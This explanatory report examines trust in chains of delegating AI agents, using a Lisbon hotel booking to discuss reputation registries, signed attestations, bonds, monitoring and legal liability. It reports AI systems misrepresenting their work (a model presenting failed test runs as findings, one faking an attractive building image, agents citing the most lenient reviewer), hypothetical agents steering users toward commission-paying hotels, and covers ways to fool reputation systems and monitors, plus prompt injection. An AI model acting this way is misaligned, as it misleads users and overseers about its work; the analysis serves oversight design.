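C's reputation adds the experience of people and agents who have already dealt with it. Tomašev and colleagues describe three ways to record this experience. A ledger that nobody can alter could list each completed job, with its cost, whether it was on time and the client's verdict. Clients could issue signed credentials for particular skills, and B could search these for a skill such as "refundable hotel bookings in Portugal". A behaviour score would rate how an agent works, including how clearly it explains its decisions and whether it follows safety rules.

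An agent can improve its record on a ledger by accepting only easy jobs. If C books five hundred single nights at large chain hotels, its success rate will be excellent, but that is little evidence that it can find a quiet room. Credentials for particular skills reduce this problem, provided the clients who sign them are real and honest. Behaviour scores can be unreliable because the reasoning a model writes down does not always match how it reached its answer. Rivals can also damage C's record by hiring it and falsely reporting that it failed.

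Fake customers are a greater threat to all of these records. In a Sybil attack, one party creates many identities that appear to be independent. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives the example of an agent that registers many others, which vouch for one another and build up clean histories. An agent checking the records sees a popular, well-reviewed supplier, because the fake reviews far outnumber any warnings from real customers.

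ERC-8004 is a proposed standard for agent registries on public blockchains, where anyone can register an agent or rate one. For *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every registration and rating on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026, covering more than 170,000 agents.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents with a valid file and a service address | 3% | 4% | 15% |
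| Reviewers flagged as probable fakes | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings without evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Rated agents left with no ratings after removing the flagged ones | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of lifting an agent's score to 90 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

The researchers flagged reviewers whose accounts had first received money from the same source. This evidence is circumstantial, since one source can fund unrelated people. The lack of proof of purchase is stronger evidence, since only 6.2 percent of reviewers on Base had ever sent the kind of payment that agents normally use there.

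Manipulation is cheap because the registry's summary function takes a plain average and the standard sets almost no limit on the size of a rating. To move the average of n ratings from m to a target t, an attacker needs one rating of

v = (n + 1)t − nm

The most-reviewed agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9. A single rating of about −155,000 would bring that average to zero. Capping ratings at 100 would stop this, but the typical agent would still need only one more perfect score to reach an average of 90.

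The standard's designers expected users to choose which reviewers to count rather than rely on the raw average, and they expected other companies to build better scores. Xiong and colleagues found that no system for rating the reviewers exists yet. Little money is at stake so far, as the median agent on Base had received 70 cents.

One remedy is to base ratings on payments rather than opinions. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) built ratings from 66 million agent payments over 157 days. A seller's rating for a given buyer depends on the payment paths linking the seller to buyers and sellers that the buyer already trusts. In simulated attacks on 813 buyers, manipulating the ratings cost 20 percent of the buyers' total spending. It was about 23 times harder than under the usual method, which recommends what similar buyers chose.

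These payments totalled $6.1 million, or about nine cents each. At that price, an agent can buy the same data service hundreds of times, and repeat purchases are a fair sign that the service works. A traveller may book a trip to Lisbon once in ten years, so a payment to C shows only that somebody booked.

*AgentValve* (2026) instead limits how much money a reputation can put at risk. A buyer that relies on a public score could hand over any amount. Under AgentValve, agents extend limited amounts of trust to one another. If honest agents extend at most $500 in total to a group of accounts, that total stays at $500 even if the owner adds a thousand more accounts that praise one another.

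Good information about sellers helps only if it affects the buyer's choice. *Agent Bazaar* (2026) simulated a used-car market with twelve sellers, some controlled by a single fraudster. Honest sellers kept nearly perfect reputation scores while fraudulent sellers' scores fell to between 0.4 and 0.5, but the buying agents did not use this difference systematically. They still avoided most of the fraud. When nine of the twelve sellers were fraudulent, those nine took 10 to 17 percent of the revenue. However, the buyers also made fewer bids, so honest sellers may have lost business too.

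### B's signed report on C

C's reputation is based on its earlier jobs. For the Lisbon booking itself, Tomašev and colleagues propose that each agent check the one it hired and sign a report, called an attestation. B examines C's work, writes something like "hotel booked, quality score 0.87", signs it and sends it to A. A then checks B's own work and whether B checked C properly. In a longer chain, C would do the same for any agent it hired, and the signed reports would be sent up the chain together.

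A therefore monitors B's ability to monitor C, and can require an independent body to certify B's checking procedures. A then has to trust the certifier, but a few certifiers are easier to get to know than thousands of hotel agents. Having B sign its reports also makes it harder for B to deny later what it told A.

The report is only as reliable as B's method of checking. Tomašev and colleagues list four methods, each of which can establish something different about a hotel booking.

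| Method | Can establish | Cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| Direct inspection | That the hotel has the reservation, at this price and with these cancellation terms | That the room is quiet, before anyone sleeps there |
| Outside audit | That C passed over better rooms, if the auditor knows what was available | What was available, if nobody kept a record |
| Cryptographic proof | That C's program ranked a given list of rooms by a given rule | That the list was complete and the descriptions were true |
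| Agreement among several checkers | That most of them would also have chosen this room | That they don't all share the same mistake |

Direct inspection reveals the most for the least effort. One message to the hotel exposes an invented reservation or a non-refundable rate that C reported as refundable. To detect steering, B needs either an outside audit or its own search, run when C chooses because the $800 room may be gone the next day.

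A cryptographic proof can show that a specific program produced an output from a given input, without revealing the input. C could use one to show that it ranked rooms by price and ignored commission, while keeping its contract rates secret. But the proof would still be valid if the input included a hotel's false claim about soundproofing.

One way to check a booking is to have several agents judge it separately and reward those in the majority. Each checker does best by giving the answer it expects from the others, which should be the truth if the truth is the easiest answer to predict. That is doubtful when the checkers run on similar models. In Microsoft's market simulation, models strongly preferred the first offer they received, so five checkers could all approve the first hotel on the list because it came first.

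Tomašev and colleagues recommend splitting a job until someone can check every part, and only then delegating it. Instead of asking for a "quiet" room, B could ask for one that faces the courtyard, is above the third floor and has no bar next door. The hotel can confirm all of these, though the room may still be noisy if it is next to the lift.

C's operator could also replace C's model after B had checked it. For sensitive tasks, Tomašev and colleagues suggest running an agent in a protected area of a processor that can prove to outsiders which code it is running. This could show B that C's software is the version B tested. But if that software queries a model on another computer, the proof would have to cover that model too.

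### Proof of who delivered what

When something goes wrong, an investigator needs to know which company sent a given message and who hired that company. *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Liu and Yu, 2026) finds two gaps in the evidence that existing credentials provide. A credential can show that an agent had permission to act, but it doesn't tie the agent to the exact text it later delivered. And if only the hired agent's company signs the record of a handover, a thief who steals that company's key can claim that any other company hired it.

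The software that hosts C closes the first gap by computing a fingerprint of each output and signing it before the output leaves. C's language model never holds the signing key, so planted text cannot make it sign something else. The companies behind B and C close the second gap by both signing the same record of the handover. The record includes a fingerprint of B's own record and the length of the chain so far, which exposes any later attempt to remove a link. These records show what C's company sent, which permission tokens cannot do because they only cover what C was allowed to do.

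Liu and Yu compared this design with two simpler ones in which only the hired company signs. Under both simpler designs, an attacker with a key stolen from C's company could attach itself to any parent. The two-signature design rejected the attempt because the attacker didn't have the parent's key.

The researchers also altered valid records in 27,000 ways, for example by removing a middle agent or moving one to a different chain. All three designs rejected every altered record. This mainly shows that the software applies its own rules correctly, since they chose the types of alteration in advance.

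In a live test, one agent found another through its A2A card, and the second used an MCP tool and a language model to write a reply. Over 30 tasks, the average time was 770.8 milliseconds without any evidence and 813.1 with double signatures, an increase of 5.5 percent. The simpler single-signature design took 826.2 milliseconds although it does less work, so some of the difference is probably chance. A person booking a hotel would not notice either delay. In a separate test on three Amazon cloud servers, all 1,000 valid chains passed, and checking one took about five milliseconds.

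Liu and Yu state that a signature cannot show that an output was harmless, so it helps only after a bad recommendation, when B wants to prove which company sent it.

The design also assumes that the hosting software is honest, that a registry admits only approved companies, and that an attacker does not control both ends of a handover. The handover fails if B's company is not online to sign. If B's company is willing to cheat, it can still hide a supplier by obtaining C's answer privately and having its own software sign it as B's work. A would then see a complete chain that ended at B.

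### When a bond makes cheating unprofitable

If A and B can't tell whether C is honest, they may be able to make dishonesty expensive. Suppose C can gain $60 by steering the user to a worse hotel. Before it starts, C deposits a bond of $600. If someone detects the cheating, C loses both the bond and the $60. With a probability of detection p, the expected profit from cheating is

(1 − p) × $60 − p × $600 = $60 − $660p

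This reaches zero when p = 60/660, or about 9 percent. If B always recognised cheating when it checked, checking one booking in ten at random would be enough, and honest agents would lose only the use of their deposit. At 5 percent interest, locking up $600 for three months costs $7.50.

The probability that B detects a dishonest booking is the share of bookings it checks multiplied by the chance that it recognises a dishonest booking when it checks one.

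| Chance that a check recognises cheating | Share of bookings to check with a $600 bond | Bond needed if B checks every booking |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 9% | None |
| 50% | 18% | $60 |
| 20% | 45% | $240 |
| 5% | Impossible | $1,140 |

An invented reservation belongs near the top of the table because the hotel can confirm that it doesn't exist. Steering looks like an honest mistake, and a check that punishes every bad choice will also take bonds from honest agents, so steering belongs near the bottom. If checks wrongly penalized 2 percent of honest bookings, C would lose an average of $12 per booking and would have to raise its fee by that amount.

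The procedure for disputes also affects the odds. Under the scheme of Tomašev and colleagues, a job counts as successful unless the client objects within a set period and deposits a bond of the same size. A panel of human experts or AI agents then decides any dispute that software cannot settle. A client who suspects a $60 loss would have to deposit $600 to dispute it. In the Lisbon chain, that client is B, but the user, two hops away, is the one who heard the noise.

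The period for objections also has to last until the user can discover a problem. If the user books in March for a stay in June and C gets its bond back in April, the user discovers that the room is noisy too late for the bond to be taken. Tomašev and colleagues propose lowering C's reputation retroactively in such cases, which works only if C keeps its name.

A single bond also must not cover many bookings at once. If C cheats on a hundred bookings backed by the same $600 and B detects the cheating in 9 percent of them, C keeps about $5,460 and loses $600.

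The loss of a bond hurts C whatever it calls itself next. The loss of a reputation hurts much less if C can start again under a new name. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, model this choice. An agent handles business worth v, earns a fee f on each dollar and could steal a share θ. It deposits a share s of v as a stake, which costs it a for each dollar deposited, and starting again after a theft costs R. Leaving aside the cost of providing good service, stealing pays more than honest work in the short run if

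(θ − f − s(1 − a)) × v > R

Suppose C could steal 30 percent of the money it handles or earn 10 percent honestly, and would need $5,000 to start again after a theft. With no stake and $20,000 of business, theft brings in $4,000 more than honest work, less than the cost of starting again. Once C's reputation has grown and it handles $100,000, theft brings in $20,000 more. A good reputation gives C more to lose, but it also lets C steal more. If each dollar of stake costs C two cents, it would have to deposit about 15 percent of the $100,000 to remove this short-term advantage.

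The formula leaves out the future income that C loses if it ruins its reputation. This loss may be enough to keep C honest without any stake if a new agent needs years to win customers, but it is small if a new agent can buy a convincing history for a few cents, as on the ERC-8004 registries. Gatta and colleagues also point out that stakes make honest work less profitable, which can lead honest agents to put less effort into it.

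*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends binding every agent to a human principal in a way that lets others see when several agents have the same principal. B could then recognise a newly registered hotel agent as the old C, and a hundred glowing reviews as the work of one customer. An operator could still hide behind a new company or a hired front man, but that costs more than creating another account.

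## Why nobody can review every step of a long autonomous run

Ratings, bonds and signed reports matter because the user can't watch everything the agents do. If the user could, and could stop A, B or C in time, it would matter much less who runs C. That may be possible for a short errand, but not for a whole trip.

A step here means one action an agent takes outside its own model, such as opening a web page, asking for a price, writing to another agent or paying. A run is the full series of steps between the user's request and the final report. Reviewing a step means looking at it with enough information to judge whether it serves the user, while there is still time to stop or undo it. Clicking "approve" without reading does not count as review, though the log will show an approval either way.

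Suppose the Lisbon trip takes 2,000 steps. C could use several hundred of them just by opening 100 hotel listings and checking the rates, cancellation terms and reviews for each. If the user spends 15 seconds on every step, the review takes

2,000 × 15 seconds = 30,000 seconds = 8 hours 20 minutes

Most travellers could book a flight, a room and two car rides by hand in an evening. Fifteen seconds per step is also a low estimate, because it is enough time to read "open listing 43" but not a page of cancellation terms. If one step in fifty took three minutes to review, the full review would take more than ten hours.

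### Volume, visibility and meaning

Professionals have the same problem with volume. Inc. Russia reports on an incident in which about 12,000 AI agents coordinated their actions faster than people could record them. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, one of three auditors who investigated it, said there was too much data to work through without help from AI. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* describes incidents in which even organisations that were testing models took at least several days, and sometimes months, to notice unwanted actions.

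Even a user with time to review every step could not see most of the run. Suppose A takes 60 of the 2,000 steps, B takes 140, and the three specialists take the other 1,800. The user can open only A's log, which covers 3 percent of the run, because the rest is on other companies' computers. Tomašev and colleagues point out that A has a contract with B, and B has one with C, but neither contract gives A the right to inspect C. The companies may also use different monitoring systems, and C's operator may refuse to share a log that reveals its methods or other customers' data. A would get B's signed verdict on C's work, but not the steps behind it.

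A reviewer with access to every log could read each step and find nothing wrong. Suppose a user asks for a quiet, refundable room in Lisbon, and 400 rooms fit the dates and budget. C narrows the search to rooms with breakfast, which leaves 180, then to the historic centre, which leaves 70, and then to hotels with at least four stars, which leaves 20. Finally, it filters for instant confirmation, and the three remaining rooms all belong to a hotel group that pays C's operator a commission. A good travel agent might use any of these filters, but the user requested none of them, and together they removed every hotel that doesn't pay commission.

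A reviewer would need the user's original request and a list of the rooms that each filter removed to notice this. Tomašev and colleagues describe a similar difficulty with deliberate attackers, who can split a harmful job into harmless-looking parts so that its purpose appears only when someone combines the results. An innocent step can also look alarming out of context. For example, C might cancel a confirmed reservation because it has found a better, cheaper room.

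### What people do when an agent asks permission

Most of the evidence on how people supervise agents comes from programming, where agents have been in heavy use the longest. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers millions of interactions, including sessions with the company's programming agent, Claude Code. Claude Code typically worked for about 45 seconds before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. But the longest stretches grew quickly. One in a thousand lasted more than about 25 minutes in early October 2025 and more than 45 minutes by January 2026, though that figure then fell somewhat.

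Some runs are now far longer. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, an Anthropic engineer asked Claude Fable 5.2 to design an operating system, and the model coordinated more than 1,000 sub-agents around the clock for eight days. Everyday computer tasks are closer in length to the Lisbon trip. OpenAI estimates that GPT-6 Astra needs roughly 40 minutes per task on a benchmark of such work, compared with 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the agents booked the Lisbon trip in 40 minutes, a full review would take more than twelve times as long as the booking, and each faster model would increase that ratio.

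Programming agents have traditionally asked for permission before running a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of these requests. Most of the commands are probably safe, so the approval rate alone doesn't show that users are careless. But in a quarter of interactive sessions, users avoid the requests altogether by starting with the permission checks switched off.

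The company also commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not for what. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. About 17 percent refused when the command came early in a session, but about 5 percent did after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89 percent of the same commands, however long the session had lasted.

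The human testers refused only six commands that the automated check had allowed, so adding their reviews to the check would have raised the share stopped from 89.0 to 89.6 percent.

People would probably do somewhat better with their own money. The testers worked in an artificial environment where they lost nothing by making a mistake, and Anthropic was arguing for a change to its own product. Still, the decline during the session is a problem for anyone who wants to approve all 2,000 steps of the Lisbon trip. If a single bad step is equally likely anywhere in the run, it will almost certainly come after the fiftieth request. A traveller who became as inattentive as the testers would have about a 5 percent chance of stopping it.

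In Anthropic's February data, new users let Claude Code work without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while users who had completed 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users have switched from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in when something goes wrong.

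That is a plausible reading, and the approach may work well for programming, where a user can often restore an earlier version of a file. It would work less well for a traveller who interrupts D just after it has bought a non-refundable ticket. Users also interrupt for reasons other than careful supervision. In 17 percent of cases the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in another 7 percent the user had already received enough help.

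Tomašev and colleagues use ideas from research on organisations and automation that help explain why users stop reviewing an agent's steps. People who supervise agents develop a zone of indifference, a range of requests they accept without scrutiny, just as the agents do. After forty harmless requests to open a hotel page, the user will probably approve the forty-first without checking what it contains. Alarm fatigue comes instead from constant warnings, many of them false, which people stop responding to, so adding more warnings can leave the user less safe.

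Span of control is the number of workers that one manager can effectively supervise. It depends on the work, and Tomašev and colleagues consider it crucial to establish how many AI agents a human expert can oversee without excessive fatigue or too many errors. In the Lisbon example, a user who checks every step can't oversee even one agent, because they could review 120 steps in half an hour and C alone might take 900.

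### When another model does the reading

In August 2026, Anthropic made the automated check the default for most Claude Code users. The check examines each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own systems. Suppose A's provider uses a similar reviewer for the Lisbon trip and can somehow see all 2,000 steps. One of them is harmful. The reviewer detects 90 percent of harmful steps and raises a false alarm on 1 percent of harmless ones. On average, it produces

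```
True alarms:    1 × 0.90      =  0.9
False alarms:   1,999 × 0.01  = 20.0

Chance that an alarm is real  = 0.9 / 20.9 = 4.3%
```

The reviewer judges 99 percent of the steps correctly, but about 96 percent of its alarms are false because harmless steps far outnumber harmful ones. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1 in 100 harmless steps to about 1 in 2,200.

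Reviewing 21 alarms at two minutes each would take about 40 minutes, much less than reviewing all 2,000 steps. But most trips won't contain a harmful step. If one trip in fifty does, a frequent traveller would see about 1,000 false alarms for every real one, and would probably stop reading them long before the real one appeared.

A second check can remove most of the false alarms. The safety company Apollo Research sells a monitoring tool, Watcher, in which a fast general filter passes suspicious actions to a more specialised one, according to Inc. Russia. The second filter can block an action or ask a person to confirm it. If both filters had the error rates in the Lisbon example and made their mistakes independently, 80 percent of the steps flagged by both would be harmful, but the pair would catch only 81 percent of harmful steps, compared with 90 percent for one filter alone.

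The mistakes won't be independent if both filters use the same model, or if the reviewer resembles the agent whose work it reviews. Some models also favour their own work, so A might choose its own itinerary over a better one from another agent.

Studies disagree about how widespread this bias is. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked answers to medical questions, and all eight favoured their own. On average, a model placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did. But *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) found that only 8 of 20 models favoured their own work, while 9 marked it down and 3 did neither. B would therefore have to test the model it uses as a reviewer, and retest it after an update.

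AI reviewers can also overrate work that isn't their own. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* describes an attempt to replace the human judges of freelance projects with an AI judge. The AI judge ranked the models correctly but scored GPT-5.5 almost three times too high and Opus 4.8 about two and a half times too high. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a building, while its 3D model was flawed. To notice this, a judge had to open the 3D model in the proper software, which AI agents still do badly. A reviewer that reads C's description of a hotel but never opens the hotel's own terms would make the same kind of mistake.

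An agent with several reviewers can also cite the most favorable one. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* describes six-day research projects in which agents used several automated tools to review their drafts. The agents gave too much weight to the most lenient tool, which had recommended acceptance, and cited it in their final reports. Human experts rejected both papers. If C could choose who checked its hotel recommendations, B should expect the report to be too favorable.

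The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) adds that several of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening. Inc. Russia cites the programmer Simon Willison, who prefers detailed records of network traffic to AI monitors because a model that suspects surveillance may try to deceive the model watching it. Such records could show which hotels C contacted and whether it sent data anywhere else, but only C's operator would have them.

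Anthropic's 89 percent figure also comes from clearly dangerous commands. A reservation for $1,190 looks the same whether or not C chose the room honestly, and every purchase on the trip reaches outside the user's own systems. A reviewer that treated outside contact as suspicious would stop every booking, but without that signal it would have little evidence to judge by.

### Choosing what to check

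Since nobody can review everything, the user needs a rule for what to check. The table applies four such rules to three things that could go wrong on the Lisbon trip, assuming the user pays attention to whatever the rule selects.

| What the user checks | D is about to buy a non-refundable ticket for the wrong day | B sends C a passport number | C passes over an $800 room and books one for $1,190 |
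|---|---|---|---|
| Irreversible steps | Stops it | Stops it only if the rule covers sending data | Misses it if the room is refundable |
| 100 steps chosen at random | 5% chance of finding it, probably too late | 5% chance of finding it, too late | Good chance, if C's log is open and many steps favour one hotel |
| The finished bookings | Finds it too late for a refund | Misses it | Finds it only with a separate search |
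| Payments above $200 | Stops it | Misses it | Shows the price but not the cheaper room |

Checking only the irreversible steps gives the user the most protection for the reading it takes. Anthropic used Claude to estimate that 0.8 percent of the actions agents took through its public programming interface were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Almost half of the actions came from software engineering, so the share for travel could be quite different. At the same rate, the Lisbon trip would have 16 irreversible steps, which the user could check in about half an hour at two minutes each. Tomašev and colleagues also want agents to get explicit confirmation before such steps.

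But somebody has to decide which steps are irreversible. If C misreads a non-refundable rate as refundable, it will not ask the user for confirmation. A booking can also become irreversible over time. If a hotel allows free cancellation until midnight on 10 May, the user then loses the right to a refund without any agent acting, so there is no step to review. A should therefore remind the user a few days before the deadline.

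If the user picks steps to read at random, an agent can't predict which ones they will check. When one of the 2,000 steps is harmful, reading *k* of them gives a *k*/2,000 chance of finding it, so a sample of 100, which takes 25 minutes to read, has a 5 percent chance. But if C has slanted 40 steps towards one hotel group, the same sample has about an 87 percent chance of including at least one of them. Sampling is therefore better at finding repeated behaviour than a single harmful step, and it is more useful to B's operator, which can compare hundreds of C's bookings, than to a traveller who has only one.

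Whoever reviews the sample must also be able to recognise a biased step. A filter for four-star hotels would not look suspicious on its own, but it would if it appeared in a third of all bookings and was always followed by a reservation with the same hotel group.

Checking the result takes the same effort whether the agents took 200 steps or 20,000. The user can compare the dates on the ticket and the hotel reservation, add up the prices and read the cancellation terms in perhaps ten minutes. They should get these details from the airline and the hotel, because A's summary may repeat an error. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment at the research group Epoch AI in which GPT-6 Astra set a limit too low, so that 22 percent of its test runs could not return an answer. The model then presented these failures as an important finding about the systems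 it was testing. C could similarly fail to load 22 hotel pages out of 100 and report that those hotels were full.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) has a subtitle that is a good warning about such reports: "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise." A check with the hotel would show that the reservation exists, but not that the 22 missing hotels had rooms or that C had kept a passport number.

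Requiring fresh approval only for spending above a threshold limits the number of interruptions. With a threshold of $200, A would ask the user about the flights and the hotel but not about the cars. Like a spending cap, the threshold should apply to the total that each agent has spent since the last approval, or C could book five nights separately at $190 each without asking. The user also has to be available. If an airline holds a fare for 20 minutes and the request arrives at three in the morning, a sleeping user will lose the fare and may raise the threshold to avoid losing another.

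An agent can also decide when to ask. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. Such questions are useful when an agent is unsure whether "quiet" matters more than "central". In the Lisbon chain, though, C would ask B, which might answer without telling the user, and a hijacked C would have no reason to ask.

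What the user sees at each approval probably matters as much as how often A asks. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject only 3 percent of permission requests but 39 percent of plans. Some of that difference is a matter of taste, and users may reject a plan without having found a danger in it. But the difference suggests that people think harder about a whole proposal than about one command. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that routine, low-risk work should proceed without interruption, while uncertain cases should require some effort from the user, such as giving a reason for a decision.

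For the Lisbon booking, A could show the user its search criteria before the run starts. "Four stars, breakfast, historic centre, instant confirmation" takes ten seconds to read, and a user who wanted only a quiet room would probably strike out most of it. B would need to pass on the edited criteria, and C would need to follow them. Before paying, A could show the user three rooms that meet the criteria, with prices and cancellation terms, including one from a search that C did not run. None of this would protect the passport number, so B should not send it to C.

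## Who bears the loss when one agent in the chain fails

Suppose a user asks agent A for a refundable hotel room in Lisbon. A hires agent B, B hires agent C, and C mistakenly books a non-refundable room for $1,150. The user falls ill before the trip, and the hotel, which charged its advertised price, keeps the money. The user wants the $1,150 back but has dealt only with A.

### Subagents and package holidays

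American courts often follow the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of the common law that the American Law Institute published in 2006. Section 3.15 defines a subagent as a person an agent appoints to do work the agent agreed to do for the principal. The appointing agent is responsible to the principal for the subagent's conduct. If A, B and C were human travel agents, the user could claim the $1,150 from A, A could claim it from B, and B from C.

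If the agent appoints someone to work directly for the principal, however, that person is a coagent, and the agent is not normally responsible for the coagent's mistakes. The Indian Contract Act makes a similar distinction. An agent is responsible for a properly appointed sub-agent, but an agent with authority to name someone else to act for the principal only has to choose that person prudently.

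The wording of the user's request could therefore affect who bears the loss. If the user says "Book me a hotel", A is responsible for whoever helps it, but if the user says "Find a hotel specialist to work for me", A can argue that C is the user's own agent. A consent screen that asks the user to approve C by name might give A the same argument, although its designers probably meant it to protect the user.

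The EU's Package Travel Directive of 2015 is simpler for travellers. A company that combines at least two kinds of travel service for one trip, such as a flight and a hotel, is usually the organiser of a package. Article 13 makes the organiser responsible for every service in the package, even if another company performs it. The organiser can seek compensation from that company. The organiser must also hold security so that travellers get refunds if it becomes insolvent. Under Article 21, a trader who agrees to arrange a package is liable for errors during the booking, unless the traveller or extraordinary circumstances caused them. Booking a non-refundable rate by mistake looks like such an error.

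EU negotiators provisionally agreed on a revision of the directive in December 2025. The revision mainly concerns refunds, vouchers and insolvency, and it keeps the organiser responsible for the whole package.

### Do these rules reach AI agents?

Under the Restatement, a computer program cannot be an agent. Its commentary describes programs as instruments of the people who use them. C therefore owes the user nothing, but the company that runs C is a legal person and could be a subagent. If C is the user's instrument, the mistake is legally the user's own, but if C belongs to a company that agreed to book hotels for others, that company may have to pay.

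A provider may try to avoid liability by stating in its terms that it only supplies software. Under section 1.02 of the Restatement, that label does not determine whether the provider is legally the user's agent. A court would look at whether the provider agreed to act on the user's behalf and under the user's control. A service that chooses suppliers and spends the user's money fits that description better than a program the user runs at home.

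Courts have begun to consider who is liable when an AI agent fails. One court allowed discrimination claims against the HR software company Workday to proceed, without deciding them, on the theory that its screening tool acted as an agent of the employers using it, according to CPI's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026). CPI also cites the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, which notes that contracts between a vendor and the businesses using its tools do not bind consumers.

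The EU directive avoids the problem because it applies to traders whether or not they are agents. Under Article 23, an organiser cannot escape its duties by declaring that it is only an intermediary. If A's provider sold the Lisbon flights and hotel together for one price, it would probably be the organiser, however many AI agents it used. The case is harder if A only finds the offers and the user buys separately from the airline and the hotel. Linked online bookings can still count as a package if the first trader sends the traveller's name, payment details and email address to the second, and the traveller books with the second within 24 hours. But a user in the United States who buys from an American company would not normally have these rights just because the hotel is in Lisbon.

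### The $1,150 room under US payment law

Payment law settles a narrower matter, which is whether the user's bank has to return the money.

Regulation E covers electronic transfers from consumers' bank accounts, including debit card payments. Under the definition in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, a transfer is unauthorised only if someone other than the consumer initiates it without actual authority and the consumer receives no benefit from it. The definition also excludes transfers by anyone the consumer gave the "access device" to, unless the consumer has told the bank that this person may no longer make transfers. An access device is a card, code or other means of reaching the account, according to the CFPB's *§ 1005.2 Definitions*.

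A user who gave A a debit card number therefore has a weak claim. The user does have one argument, which is that the exclusion covers a person who got the device from the consumer, and C got the card number from B. But the bank could answer that A had permission to pass it on. The bank could also argue that the user benefited by getting a valid reservation in Lisbon, and this might defeat the claim by itself.

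Regulation Z, which covers credit cards, gives cardholders no more protection against an agent who disobeys instructions. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions* (2014) counts a payment as authorised if the person making it had actual, implied or apparent authority. Under the CFPB's *Comment for 1026.12*, a cardholder who lends a card to a relative or co-worker still has to pay if that person exceeds the authority given, unless the cardholder had already told the card issuer to stop accepting that person's purchases.

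Credit cards offer a second route. If a merchant won't resolve a dispute, the cardholder can raise the same claim against the card issuer, up to the amount still unpaid on that purchase. The regulation generally limits this to purchases of more than $50 made in the cardholder's home state or within 100 miles of home. State law determines where an online purchase took place, so a Lisbon hotel booking might fall outside the limit. More importantly, according to the CFPB comment, the rule only preserves claims the cardholder already has against the merchant. C accepted a rate the hotel had clearly marked as non-refundable, so the user probably has no such claim.

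The user could instead report a billing error, which covers services the consumer did not accept or the merchant did not deliver as agreed. This route has no distance limit, but the hotel can reply that it offered the room C agreed to take.

| What happens | Debit card | Credit card |
|---|---|---|
| C books a non-refundable room against instructions | User probably pays | User probably pays |
| The hotel promises a refund, then refuses it | Regulation E gives no claim against the bank | User can take the dispute to the issuer, within the limits above |
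| C pays after the user has told the bank to refuse it | Payment counts as unauthorised | Payment counts as unauthorised |
| A thief copies the card number and books online | User's liability is limited if they report it in time | User owes nothing |

On paper, then, a credit card helps much more when the hotel breaks a promise than when C disobeys. Cardholders may do better in practice, because people who simply dislike an agent's choice have an incentive to describe it as a failure of acceptance or delivery, as a legal analysis on Mondaq warns. If the issuer accepts the claim, it credits the customer and the merchant usually bears the loss.

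Prompt injection makes the legal position less certain. Under the CFPB comment, a purchase is unauthorised if someone obtained the card, or "otherwise initiated the transaction", through fraud or robbery. If a hotel owner hid instructions in a listing, the user could argue that the owner initiated the purchase by fraud, even though C sent the payment. The official commentary on Regulation E is narrower and refers to a person who obtained the access device from the consumer by fraud. A debit card user would have a harder case, because the hotel owner never had the card.

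Payments between the companies in the chain follow other rules. Under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which every state has adopted in nearly identical form, a business and its bank can agree on a security procedure for payment orders. If the procedure is commercially reasonable and the bank follows it in good faith, the payment generally binds the business even if nobody authorised it. Suppose hostile text makes B's payment agent wire $50,000 to a fake room wholesaler. The order passes the bank's checks because it carries B's real credentials. B can avoid the loss by proving that the order came neither from anyone it had entrusted with payments nor from someone who gained access through B, but this is almost impossible when B's own agent sent the order.

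### Who should pay?

A second analysis on Mondaq calls purchases like the $1,150 room "misauthorized". The user delegated something, the agent and card were genuine, and the merchant had reason to trust the order, but the user never wanted the result. PYMNTS gives an example similar to the Lisbon trip. A person who asks an agent to book a vacation for under $3,000 has approved a budget, but not every choice the agent makes within it, such as a non-refundable fare or travel insurance.

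The best argument for making the user pay is that only the user knows what they want and how much freedom they gave the agent. The hotel and the bank cannot read the user's conversation with A. If users could cancel any purchase by explaining afterwards what they had meant, merchants would have good reason to refuse agents. Users can also set tight spending limits, and they have less reason to do so if someone else covers the loss. PYMNTS reports that Target already treats an agent's choices as the customer's own.

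This argument is strong when the user gave a vague instruction to a single agent. It is weaker for C, because the user did not choose C, could not test it and may not know it exists.

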